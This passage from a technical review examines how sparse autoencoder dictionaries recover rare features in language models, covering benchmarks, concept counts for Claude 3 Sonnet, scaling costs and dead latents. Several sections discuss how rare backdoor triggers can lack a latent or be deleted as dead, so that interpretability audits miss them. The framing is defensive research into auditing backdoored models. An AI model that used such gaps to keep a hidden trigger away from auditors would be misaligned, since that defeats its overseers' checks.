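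It begins by giving every latent a low starting probability. Let $r_i$ be the current probability for latent $i$, $u_i = \log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$ the corresponding log-odds, and $w_i$ the latent's decoder direction. In the form that Vafaii and colleagues use for the benchmark, and with the noise variance set to one, each step changes the log-odds to

$$u_i + \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(w_i^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, r_j\Big)$$

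where $\gamma$ is a constant that controls the size of the step. The first term in the brackets measures how well the latent's direction matches the activation. The second is a fixed deduction that depends on the direction's length. The third subtracts whatever part of the match other latents can already account for. If two directions overlap and one of the latents is probably on, the other needs stronger evidence.

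Statisticians call this explaining away, and Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. Before any observation, each has a 10% chance. If the lawn is wet and it is unclear whether the roof is wet, the chance of each rises to 29%. If the roof is clearly wet, the chance of rain rises to 96% and the chance of the sprinkler drops to 3%, even though the lawn is no different. For the clearly wet roof, BeFOND's estimates are 97% for rain and 2% for the sprinkler. The best estimates from an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum are 96% and 6%.

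This matters especially for rare features, because false firings can outnumber real occurrences even when their rate is low. The benchmark's rarest feature appears about 500 times in a million test activations. If its latent fired on all of those but also fired by mistake on 0.05% of the activations, about half of its firings would be false.

During training on the benchmark, the method takes a random number of these steps, between 1 and 10, for each batch. In testing it takes 200, and a latent counts as active if its final probability is above one half.

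The next stage holds these probabilities fixed and updates the decoder. If the latents' frequencies match those in the benchmark, plain gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long on the slowest part of the error as on the fastest. BeFOND uses the natural gradient instead:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(W - W^*) = -\eta\,(W - W^*)\,E\,E_p^{-1}$$

As before, $W^*$ is the best decoder for the batch and $E$ holds the latents' firing frequencies and co-occurrences, here calculated from the final probabilities. $E_p$ is the same matrix calculated from the probabilities just before the last step. If that step changed the probabilities little, $E$ and $E_p$ nearly cancel. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if $E$ is within 10% of $E_p$ in every direction, the error shrinks at 90% of the intended rate or faster.

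The match may be worse when BeFOND takes only one step, as it does for about a tenth of the batches. In that case $E_p$ comes from the starting probabilities, before BeFOND has used the activation.

### Evidence for each part of BeFOND

An ablation gives fairly direct evidence that explaining away helps. With 4,096 latents and the features compressed into 256 dimensions, BeFOND had an MCC of 0.69, which fell to 0.28 without the suppression between overlapping latents. Both versions used the same learning rates and other main settings. However, the test measured how well latents matched features in general and did not separate out the rare ones.

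The evidence for the frequency correction is harder to interpret. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND's F1 on rare features reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates, while two versions with plain gradient updates for the decoder were still below 0.28 after 100,000. But Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so other settings differed too. Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since most researchers use Adam, which already reduces the disadvantage of rare features.

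The mean-field method is a more realistic comparison because it combines iterative estimates with Adam. It scored 0.73 on rare features, against 0.95 for BeFOND, but it differs from BeFOND in more than the decoder update. The results support BeFOND as a whole more strongly than they support the correction for frequency.

The benchmark also suits a method whose latents are either on or off. A feature's strength typically varies by only about a tenth of its average, and Vafaii and colleagues turned off the setting that makes a child's strength depend on its parent's. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths more variable, F1 fell for every design they tested, because weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from interference. They did not test BeFOND, whose advantage could be smaller on such data.

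Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They tested whether a single latent could predict the answer in 113 classification tasks. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka, the best of the other methods trained on the same data. Google's public Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size, trained on 8 billion tokens, also scored 77.4%. When the classifier could use five latents, the differences were smaller, and the ranking varied with dictionary size and the measure.

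The gap was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others. BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND also gained more than the other methods from extra latents, rising from 0.786 with 16,384 latents to 0.827 with 524,288. BeFOND took about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

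These results are good evidence that BeFOND learns useful latents on a real model, but we can conclude little from them about rare features because neither test sorts features by frequency. The extra latents may represent rarer features, or they may improve the representation of common ones.

### Making the frequencies more unequal

The benchmark's main comparisons use a single frequency distribution, so they don't show how much unequal frequencies matter. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the inequality in *Beyond SAEs*. They made the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall roughly as $i^{-a}$, with $a$ set to 0 (all features equally common), 0.5, 0.7 or 1. They also varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288, for 16 settings in all, always with 768 dimensions and one latent per feature. About 60 features were present at a time. Their data was simpler than SynthSAEBench's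 in that it had no trees or built-in correlations.

Six existing dictionary designs, including ReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, generally did well when the features were few and similar in frequency. Recovery fell sharply as the features became more numerous and their frequencies less equal. This supports the theory that unequal frequencies make features harder to recover. But the scores are averages over all features, so they don't confirm that the features the dictionaries missed were the rare ones.

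Dictionaries can also fail when all features are equally common. In this setting, the average similarity between a ReLU dictionary's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.37 with 12,288. For TopK it fell from 0.98 to 0.18, barely above the similarity of about 0.15 expected between a random direction and the closest of 12,288 features. Each feature also became less common as the total grew, from about 20,000 examples in the training set to about 5,000, which could account for some of the drop. But a rare trigger would have far fewer than 5,000 examples, each seen five times.

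Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Like BeFOND, it has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the latent values that best balance reconstruction and sparsity. It then keeps the chosen latents and recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too weak. Finally, it updates the decoder, with an extra penalty when two latents that are active together point in very similar directions.

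ConSDL succeeds without giving extra weight to rare features. This suggests that identifying more accurately which latents are present can overcome much of the effect of unequal frequencies, at least when the features are independent. Matching pursuit's high scores on the rare features in SynthSAEBench are consistent with this. The frequency correction in BeFOND may therefore be less essential than the theory of learning speed implies, although nobody seems to have tested ConSDL and BeFOND on the same data.

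Better inference has to happen during training, because a better search through a finished dictionary's latents won't recover a feature whose direction the decoder never learned. Choi and colleagues kept the decoders of finished dictionaries fixed and recalculated the latent values with a careful search. With 3,072 equally common features, this raised the correlation between a ReLU dictionary's latents and the true feature strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, and for TopK it stayed at 0.02.

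### Differences between synthetic and real activations

All of these tests build activations by adding fixed directions, the structure that sparse dictionaries assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum standard. A design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that passes could still fail there.

Pairing latents with features one for one makes little sense for curved features such as temperature. Real features may also be correlated in more complicated ways than trees and weak random links can imitate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, so they had to guess at the settings, but they varied several, including the correlations and tree depth. Matryoshka kept the best overall scores for matching features, and matching pursuit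 kept the best reconstruction, so their main comparison doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice.

The number of latents matters more. With 4,096 latents on the same benchmark, Vafaii and colleagues found that matching pursuit had a slightly lower MCC than JumpReLU (0.71 against 0.74). With 16,384, its MCC was much higher (0.81 against 0.48). Real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so the test with 4,096 latents may better indicate how the methods compare on real models, but the scores on rare features come only from the test with 16,384.

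ConSDL gives some idea of how much performance can drop on real activations. The true features are unknown there, so Choi and colleagues trained the same dictionary several times and measured how similar the learned directions were. The average similarity was 0.84 across two vision models and two small language models, compared with nearly perfect similarity on synthetic data. They suggest that real models may have more features, more unequal frequencies, or features that don't lie along single directions. Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence of recovery, because every run could miss the same rare feature.

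## Large dictionaries: which rare concepts have a latent

With a real language model, researchers can check a dictionary against a list of things the model knows about. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Their count is probably still the most direct measurement of how rare a concept can be before a large dictionary leaves it out. (A concept here is anything a person can name. The model may represent it with one feature or with several.)

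### How the count worked

The researchers used three dictionaries for the same middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists that mentioned Feynman as an example would fail, but one about such physicists and especially Feynman would just pass.

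When asked, the model could list all of London's boroughs, and for many it could name tens of individual streets. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary, which would be about 19 of the 32. They take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they found.

The procedure misses a latent that ranks sixth in strength, fires on an earlier token, or has a vague explanation. It can also overstate how many concepts have a latent, because a latent that fires on one short prompt may not fire on other mentions of the same concept.

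### The frequency threshold

For the main count, Templeton and colleagues used 100 to 200 concepts in each of the four categories. They chose both common and rare concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings. They estimated how often each concept occurs by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely or never did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was about the same across categories. The cutoff was gradual, with the chance of a latent rising along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of the frequency increased.

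The position of that curve depended on the number of alive latents. A concept had an even chance of a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$p_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}}$$

and this held for all three dictionaries. When the researchers rescaled each curve by the number of alive latents, the three roughly coincided. The table gives the cutoff for each dictionary, with a hypothetical larger one for comparison.

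| Latents in total | Alive latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 1.03 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |
| not known | 1 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |

With 12 million alive latents, the cutoff is $1/12{,}000{,}000 \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$, so a concept with an even chance of having a latent appears about 83 times in a billion tokens, or slightly less often. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have the same chance, the dictionary would need about a billion alive latents, more than 80 times as many. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, and if that share stayed the same, a billion alive latents would require a dictionary of nearly 3 billion.

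The count is consistent with the theory that dictionaries fill up in order of frequency, but the cutoff fell more slowly than the power-law model predicts with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the number of alive latents grew about 11-fold, and the cutoff fell by roughly the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it should have fallen nearly 40-fold. We would expect the slower fall if concepts followed Zipf's law, a pattern common in language, in which the $n$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. Templeton and colleagues mention this as a speculative explanation.

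Three dictionaries that span a factor of 11 are weak evidence for a prediction about one 80 times larger than any of them. The largest dictionary may also have more than 12 million working latents, because a latent that fires on average once every 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being counted as dead in a 10-million-token sample.

### What the threshold doesn't settle

The text search gives only a rough frequency. It misses a name followed by a comma or a full stop, and it counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal. It also misses passages that describe something without naming it, or that name it in another language, although many of the latents respond to both. These errors could easily change a concept's frequency by a factor of two, so it probably doesn't matter that the measured cutoff was slightly below $1/n_{\text{alive}}$ rather than slightly above it.

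Single words are also the easiest case. Much of what an auditor would look for, such as an intention to mislead the user, has no single name to search for, and its frequency would be hard to define. The cutoff was similar for elements and fruit, so it may apply more widely, but all four categories consist of ordinary nouns for physical things.

A more serious problem for backdoors is that the dictionary's training data was very similar to the model's, so an element that is rare in one is rare in the other. The model may never have given the rare elements their own directions, or the dictionary may have failed to learn those directions. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell how much an element's frequency in each dataset matters. The model clearly had information about the boroughs with no latent, which favours the second explanation, but having that information doesn't require a separate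 direction for each borough.

The model could instead represent a concept by combining broader features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested 15 common concepts from a set of images and a set of Yelp reviews. With ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 were easiest to identify from several latents together. But when the comparison also included TopK dictionaries, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15. So whether a concept appears to be missing can depend on the type of dictionary as well as on the concept.

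Any count of this kind also needs a check for chance matches. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents for two image models against human labels for the images. Larger dictionaries scored better even when their weights were random, because they offered more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. The count on Claude 3 Sonnet is less exposed to this size-related inflation because the rater saw five explanations per concept, whatever the dictionary's size.

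### The cost of reaching rarer concepts

The computation needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of latents $n$ times the number of training tokens $T$. Suppose that a dictionary has to see a feature $m$ times to learn it, and that the rarest feature it can include has a frequency of about $1/n$. It then needs about $T = mn$ tokens, so the computation is

$$C \propto nT = mn^2$$

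A concept that is ten times rarer would need ten times as many latents and ten times as much data, and so 100 times as much computation. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation if the share of dead latents stays the same, since training dead latents takes computation too. The language model also has to process the additional text to produce the activations, which takes computation proportional to $T$.

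Templeton and colleagues suggest that data should grow in proportion to dictionary size, but they assume this and don't estimate $m$. In practice, data has grown more slowly. Google's Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 2 used 4 times as much data for dictionaries with 64 times as many latents (4 billion tokens for 16,000 latents and 16 billion for a million), according to AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the suite's documentation.

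If the cutoff from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to these dictionaries and every latent were alive, a concept at the cutoff would have appeared about 244,000 times in training for the smaller size and 15,000 times for the larger. For the GPT-4 dictionary, with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, it would have appeared about 2,500 times. These counts suggest that the number of latents limits existing dictionaries before the number of examples does. If a few hundred examples are enough, it should be possible to enlarge the dictionaries up to a point without adding data, and training compute would grow in proportion to size rather than to its square. Reaching concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would require more data, because such a concept would appear only 40 times in 40 billion tokens.

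A few hundred examples may not be enough, though. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, ReLU and TopK dictionaries did poorly even with about 5,000 examples per feature, although the larger number of features may also have contributed.

Using compute efficiently is also in some tension with covering rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained many dictionaries to find the size and training length that gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget. As the budget increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Following this recipe gives each latent less data as the dictionary grows, so concepts at the cutoff have fewer examples.

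### New concepts and finer versions of old ones

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra latents to divide concepts that the smaller one already had into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The eleven were more specific than the original latent and had directions close to its direction.

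The two larger dictionaries also had latents for new concepts, including a group about earthquakes in the same region of the activation space as the San Francisco latents. The smallest dictionary had no earthquake latents there, and even its nearest latents were about unrelated things.

A dictionary can keep splitting common concepts while rarer ones still have no latent, because part of a common concept may be more frequent than the whole of a rare one. Suppose one aspect of San Francisco appears once in 100,000 tokens, with strength 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the existing San Francisco latent. That latent already reconstructs 64% of the aspect's squared magnitude, so a new latent would reduce the average error by at most $10^{-5} \times 0.36 = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$. A latent for an entirely new concept of the same strength that appears once in a million tokens would reduce it by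 at most $10^{-6}$. Adding another San Francisco latent can therefore reduce the error more than adding the first latent for the new concept. These frequencies are invented, but the same is true whenever the aspect is common enough to make up for its overlap with the existing latent.

San Francisco and earthquakes are hand-picked examples, so they don't show what share of the 34 million latents went to finer versions of existing concepts. The cutoff for new concepts kept falling in step with the growing number of alive latents, which suggests that the share of extra latents spent on splitting was below "nearly all".

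Splitting can help or hinder an audit. A larger dictionary may give a dangerous detail its own latent where a small one lumps it in with a broad subject. But an auditor who wants to monitor the broad subject may then have to find and watch eleven latents instead of one, and can't be sure that the eleven together cover everything the original did.

### Latents that fire on only some of the relevant text

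A latent can be easy to interpret and still miss many examples of its concept. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this on a large scale. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and their Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent on every version.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works for thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, ten of them from among its strongest activations. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini wasn't given a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

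A latent could still score badly because the generated text was wrong. To check for this, the researchers showed people passages that had failed to activate a latent, alongside its real examples. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages to be indistinguishable from the examples. For passages that really did activate the latent, the figure was 83%. So most of the failures seem to be real misses, at least as far as a human reader can tell. (The latent could still be tracking something narrower that neither the raters nor the language model noticed.)

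They then compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the average latent missed roughly twice as large a share of relevant passages. The decline remained after controlling for how often latents fire. It also appeared in all seven types of dictionary they tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka dictionaries, which are meant to avoid some of the problems of large dictionaries.

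A few latents do much worse than the average. In one dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had explanations that scored at least 0.9 for accuracy. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A reader of the explanations would have had no reason to trust these latents less than the others.

Absorption probably contributes to the decline, because larger dictionaries have more specific latents that can fire in place of general ones. But the test doesn't identify the cause of each miss, and splitting might produce the same pattern if the narrower latents together don't quite cover the original concept.

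None of this directly measures rare latents. To be included, a latent had to activate on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, or at least once per 133,000 tokens on average. A latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens would fire about twice in that sample and be excluded. The researchers also excluded latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together these rules removed 51% of latents at the 65,000-latent dictionary size and 79% at the million-latent size. Among the remaining latents in one large dictionary, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06), but that is weak evidence about latents thousands of times rarer.

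Klotz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image models. They made pairs of images that differ in one property, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the latents matched to that property switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the human labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably to the change. They therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. However, a dictionary of that size may have no latent for a rare concept that an auditor wants to test.

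### What larger dictionaries leave in the error

The concept count starts from things that people can name. Engels and colleagues started from the other end, with the reconstruction error, and asked what kinds of structure remain in it as dictionaries grow. They assume that a dictionary with $n$ latents learns the $n$ most common features and that the error has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i>n} f_i w_i + D(x) + I(x)$$

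The sum is the contribution of features with no latent. $D(x)$ is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise, and $I(x)$ is the dictionary's errors on features that do have a latent. A linear map from the activation should predict much of the sum and of $D(x)$, but little of $I(x)$, because the encoder that produces these errors is not linear.

To estimate the parts, they fitted the linear map on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and tested it on the rest. The map explained at most 72% of the variance in the error vector. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error from token to token.

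In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with L0 held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same. This is what we would expect if larger dictionaries pick up missing features but still represent the features they have with the same kinds of errors. The trend suggests that some predictable error would remain even in very large dictionaries. In some other layers, the unpredictable part also fell somewhat.

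The evidence supports this interpretation reasonably well, though the two parts of the error aren't cleanly separated. In one check, Engels and colleagues treated a dictionary's reconstructions as activations, so they knew the true directions. They then added known amounts of noise, either to those activations or to a second reconstruction of them. Their estimates of $D(x)$ and $I(x)$ correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method didn't work when they built the activations from random directions instead. They also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction, but small.

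To test whether small and large dictionaries reconstruct the same tokens badly, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a smaller one's squared error by a constant. The predictions were accurate, although less so when the two sizes were far apart. If most of the error comes from $D(x)$ and $I(x)$, which barely change with size, the larger dictionary's error on each token will be only slightly lower than the smaller one's. So if a small dictionary reconstructs a token badly, a larger one probably will too.

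This analysis can't show whether any particular rare feature has a latent. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has only about a 2% chance of appearing at all among 247,000. But many rare features can add up. If the $n$-th most common feature really has a frequency of about $1/n$, the features from position 12 million to 120 million have a total frequency of

$$\sum_{n=12\,\text{million}}^{120\,\text{million}} \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln 10 \approx 2.3$$

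On an average token, then, about two of these features would be active, even though each is very rare. This could be one reason the error contains so much predictable structure, and it means an auditor can't treat high error on a token as a sign of anything unusual.

### Dictionaries released since the count

Researchers have released large sets of dictionaries for newer models, but nobody appears to have repeated the concept count on them. The threshold is therefore still based on one layer of one model from 2024.

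*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have from 16,000 to about a million latents, and the largest size is available for only four layers of each model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-latent size for most people looking for features connected with a particular behaviour. If the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over and all the latents are alive, a concept would need to appear about once in 262,000 tokens to have an even chance of a latent at that size. That is about 45 times the frequency required for the largest Claude dictionary. With a million latents, the required frequency would still be about 11 or 12 times that of the largest Claude dictionary.

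The training method has changed since 2024, so the threshold may have changed too. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU latents with an extra penalty on those that fire very often, and a Matryoshka loss intended to reduce absorption. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but it focuses on how developers can use the latents to improve models, not on which concepts lack a latent.

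Repeating the count on Gemma Scope 2 would show whether the threshold holds for other models and sizes. For some settings, McDougall and colleagues released several dictionaries trained from different random starting points, so the count could also show whether the same rare concepts go missing each time. But it wouldn't separate the two frequencies that matter for backdoors, which are how often a concept appears in the model's training data and how often it appears in the dictionary's, because the main dictionaries were trained on text with the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data. To separate them, researchers would need to train a dictionary on text that leaves out concepts the model has seen often.

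## Training diagnostics: dead latents and rare features

A large dictionary can leave many of its latents unused. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the share of dead latents rose from about 2% with 1 million latents to 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. The largest dictionary had 29 million more latents than the middle one, but only about 9 million more live ones.

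Reviving dead latents may cover more rare features with little extra compute, but only if the revived latents come to represent those features. How often a latent fires is poor evidence of what it represents.

### How latents die

A latent's score is the number that the encoder computes for it before applying ReLU. While the score is negative, the latent is off, and small changes to its encoder weights or decoder direction don't affect the loss, so neither gets a gradient. A latent that stays off on every token gets no updates, so it can't recover unless something else in the dictionary changes, such as a bias that all the latents share.

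In a TopK dictionary, a latent can also die with a positive score if $k$ other latents always score higher. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that both kinds of death often happen before training starts. Leaving out the biases, which start at zero, they split a latent's score into two parts:

$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x - \mu)$$

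Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $\mu$ is the average activation. The part that contains only $\mu$ is the same on every token. If it is far enough below zero, no token can raise the score above zero. How often this happens depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the size of the average activation relative to the variation between tokens. With randomly chosen encoder rows, the share of latents that ReLU keeps off from the start is about

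$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is about 1 in 100,000, and at $\gamma = 8$ it is about 30%. Competition for the $k$ places adds further deaths.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead because of ReLU and 0.89 with the share dead because of TopK. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead in a dictionary for GPT-2, but 72% were dead in one for AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. Subtracting the average activation before encoding cut the initial dead share on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. This explanation doesn't involve rare features, so a high dead share is not a sign that a model has many of them.

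Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents for every language model they tested, so the large dead shares in the Claude dictionaries probably have other causes. A high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents during training. Latents in larger dictionaries also tend to get fewer updates, because each token updates only the few latents that fire on it. In the GPT-4 dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If the number of active latents per token stays fixed, the average number of tokens that update each latent falls as about $n^{-0.35}$. A dictionary 1,000 times larger would then update each latent on about an eleventh as many tokens.

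### When a working latent looks dead

A latent can work perfectly and still look dead if the feature it tracks is rare enough. Suppose it fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of other tokens. The chance that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a sample of 10 million tokens, this gives:

| Firing frequency | Chance of looking dead |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | under 0.01% |
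| 1 in 10 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% |

Real firings are not independent, because a document that mentions a rare subject once will often mention it again. If a subject appears on one token in 10 million on average, but always ten times in the same document, those documents turn up only once per 100 million tokens. The chance that the feature never fires in a 10-million-token window then rises from 37% to about 90%.

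A researcher would need a sample of about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens. That is feasible for anyone who has trained a dictionary on billions of tokens. But a latent for a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text would not fire in a sample of such text of any size, and a researcher who deleted dead latents to save space would delete it too.

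Conversely, occasional firing doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, especially in Matryoshka dictionaries with a low L0. The benchmark's rarest feature appears on 1 activation in 2,000, so latents that fired rarely enough to count as dead almost certainly weren't good detectors for any of its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think training had settled on a poor solution.

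### The very-low-frequency cluster

Language-model dictionaries can contain many latents that almost never fire. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on a one-layer language model and plotted how often each latent fired. In one dictionary, the latents fell into two groups, one centred near 1 token in 100,000 and the other near 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. They concluded that the rarer group was probably a product of training rather than something in the language model.

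Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work in *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model and published a summary alongside the paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. The encoder rows of almost all these rare latents pointed the same way, and on one input 95% of the rare latents fired together. Latents that detect different rare concepts should have encoder rows that point in different directions. The rare latents' decoder directions did differ, so they would have looked distinct to anyone who checked only the decoder.

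The shared direction appeared again when Nanda trained a dictionary from a different random starting point, which suggested to him that the direction reflected something real about the model. He couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced a new dictionary to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers an explanation for the shared direction. Whenever a latent without a useful decoder direction fires, training pushes its value down, and its weights on most of the model's neurons shrink towards zero. A few neurons are weakly active on nearly all text. The dictionary subtracts a learned bias before encoding, which leaves these neurons with a steady nonzero value. Giving them weights of the opposite sign therefore lowers the latent's value on every token. Every such latent ends up with similar weights, and so with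 the same direction. This would also explain why the direction reappeared in Nanda's second dictionary, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model.

On this account, these latents fire rarely because the sparsity penalty suppressed them before they had learned anything, not because they represent rare concepts. Bricken and colleagues also found that longer training killed more of them, so at least some were still dying when training stopped.

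A latent that rarely fires can still be interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. A description of the latent predicted where it fired with an F1 of 0.97, and firing frequency had no visible correlation with this score across the dictionary. But this latent fired about 3,000 times as often as latents at the centre of the very-low-frequency cluster in *Towards Monosemanticity*, so it is weak evidence about latents that rare.

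Bricken and colleagues could separate the two groups, even where their frequencies overlapped, by also considering each latent's bias and how closely its encoder row matched its decoder direction. Gao and colleagues, however, found a single bell-shaped distribution rather than two groups when they plotted frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by restarting them on inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the million training steps. Each time, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and calculated the loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations. For each dead latent, they drew one of these activations with probability proportional to the square of that activation's loss.

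The latent's new decoder direction was the direction of the chosen activation. Its encoder row pointed the same way but was a fifth of the average length for alive latents, so the latent would fire weakly at first and disturb the others less. The procedure also reset the latent's bias and Adam's running estimates. It lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were probably interpretable, but it also caused sudden spikes in the loss.

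Squaring the loss makes a badly reconstructed token much more likely to be chosen, which could help a rare feature, but only if the token is in the sample. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about an 8% chance of appearing in a sample of 819,200. Suppose it does appear, the loss on its token is three times the typical loss, and 10,000 latents are dead. The expected number of latents restarted on that token is then $10{,}000 \times 9 / 819{,}200 \approx 0.11$. The overall chance that the feature gets a restarted latent is therefore around 1% each time latents are restarted. Even then, the latent starts in the direction of the whole activation, which also contains the common features on that token.

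Resampling can also destroy a latent for a rare feature. With 8,192 activations per step, 12,500 steps cover about 102 million activations. A latent that correctly fired on one in 100 million activations, on average, would have a 36% chance of looking dead at each check and about a 17% chance of surviving all four.

### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues used a gentler method, which they call AuxK. It gives dead latents a separate task, which is to reconstruct whatever the rest of the dictionary missed. During training, they flagged a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. On each token, the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, produced an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The training loss became

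$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. The extra term gives flagged latents a gradient even though they don't contribute to the main reconstruction, and it adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

They also initialized each encoder row to point in the same direction as the matching decoder column. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents were dead in a GPT-2 small dictionary with 2 million latents. With both, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which leaves about 15 million alive. The Claude dictionary with 34 million latents had fewer live latents, at 12 million, although it was for a different model.

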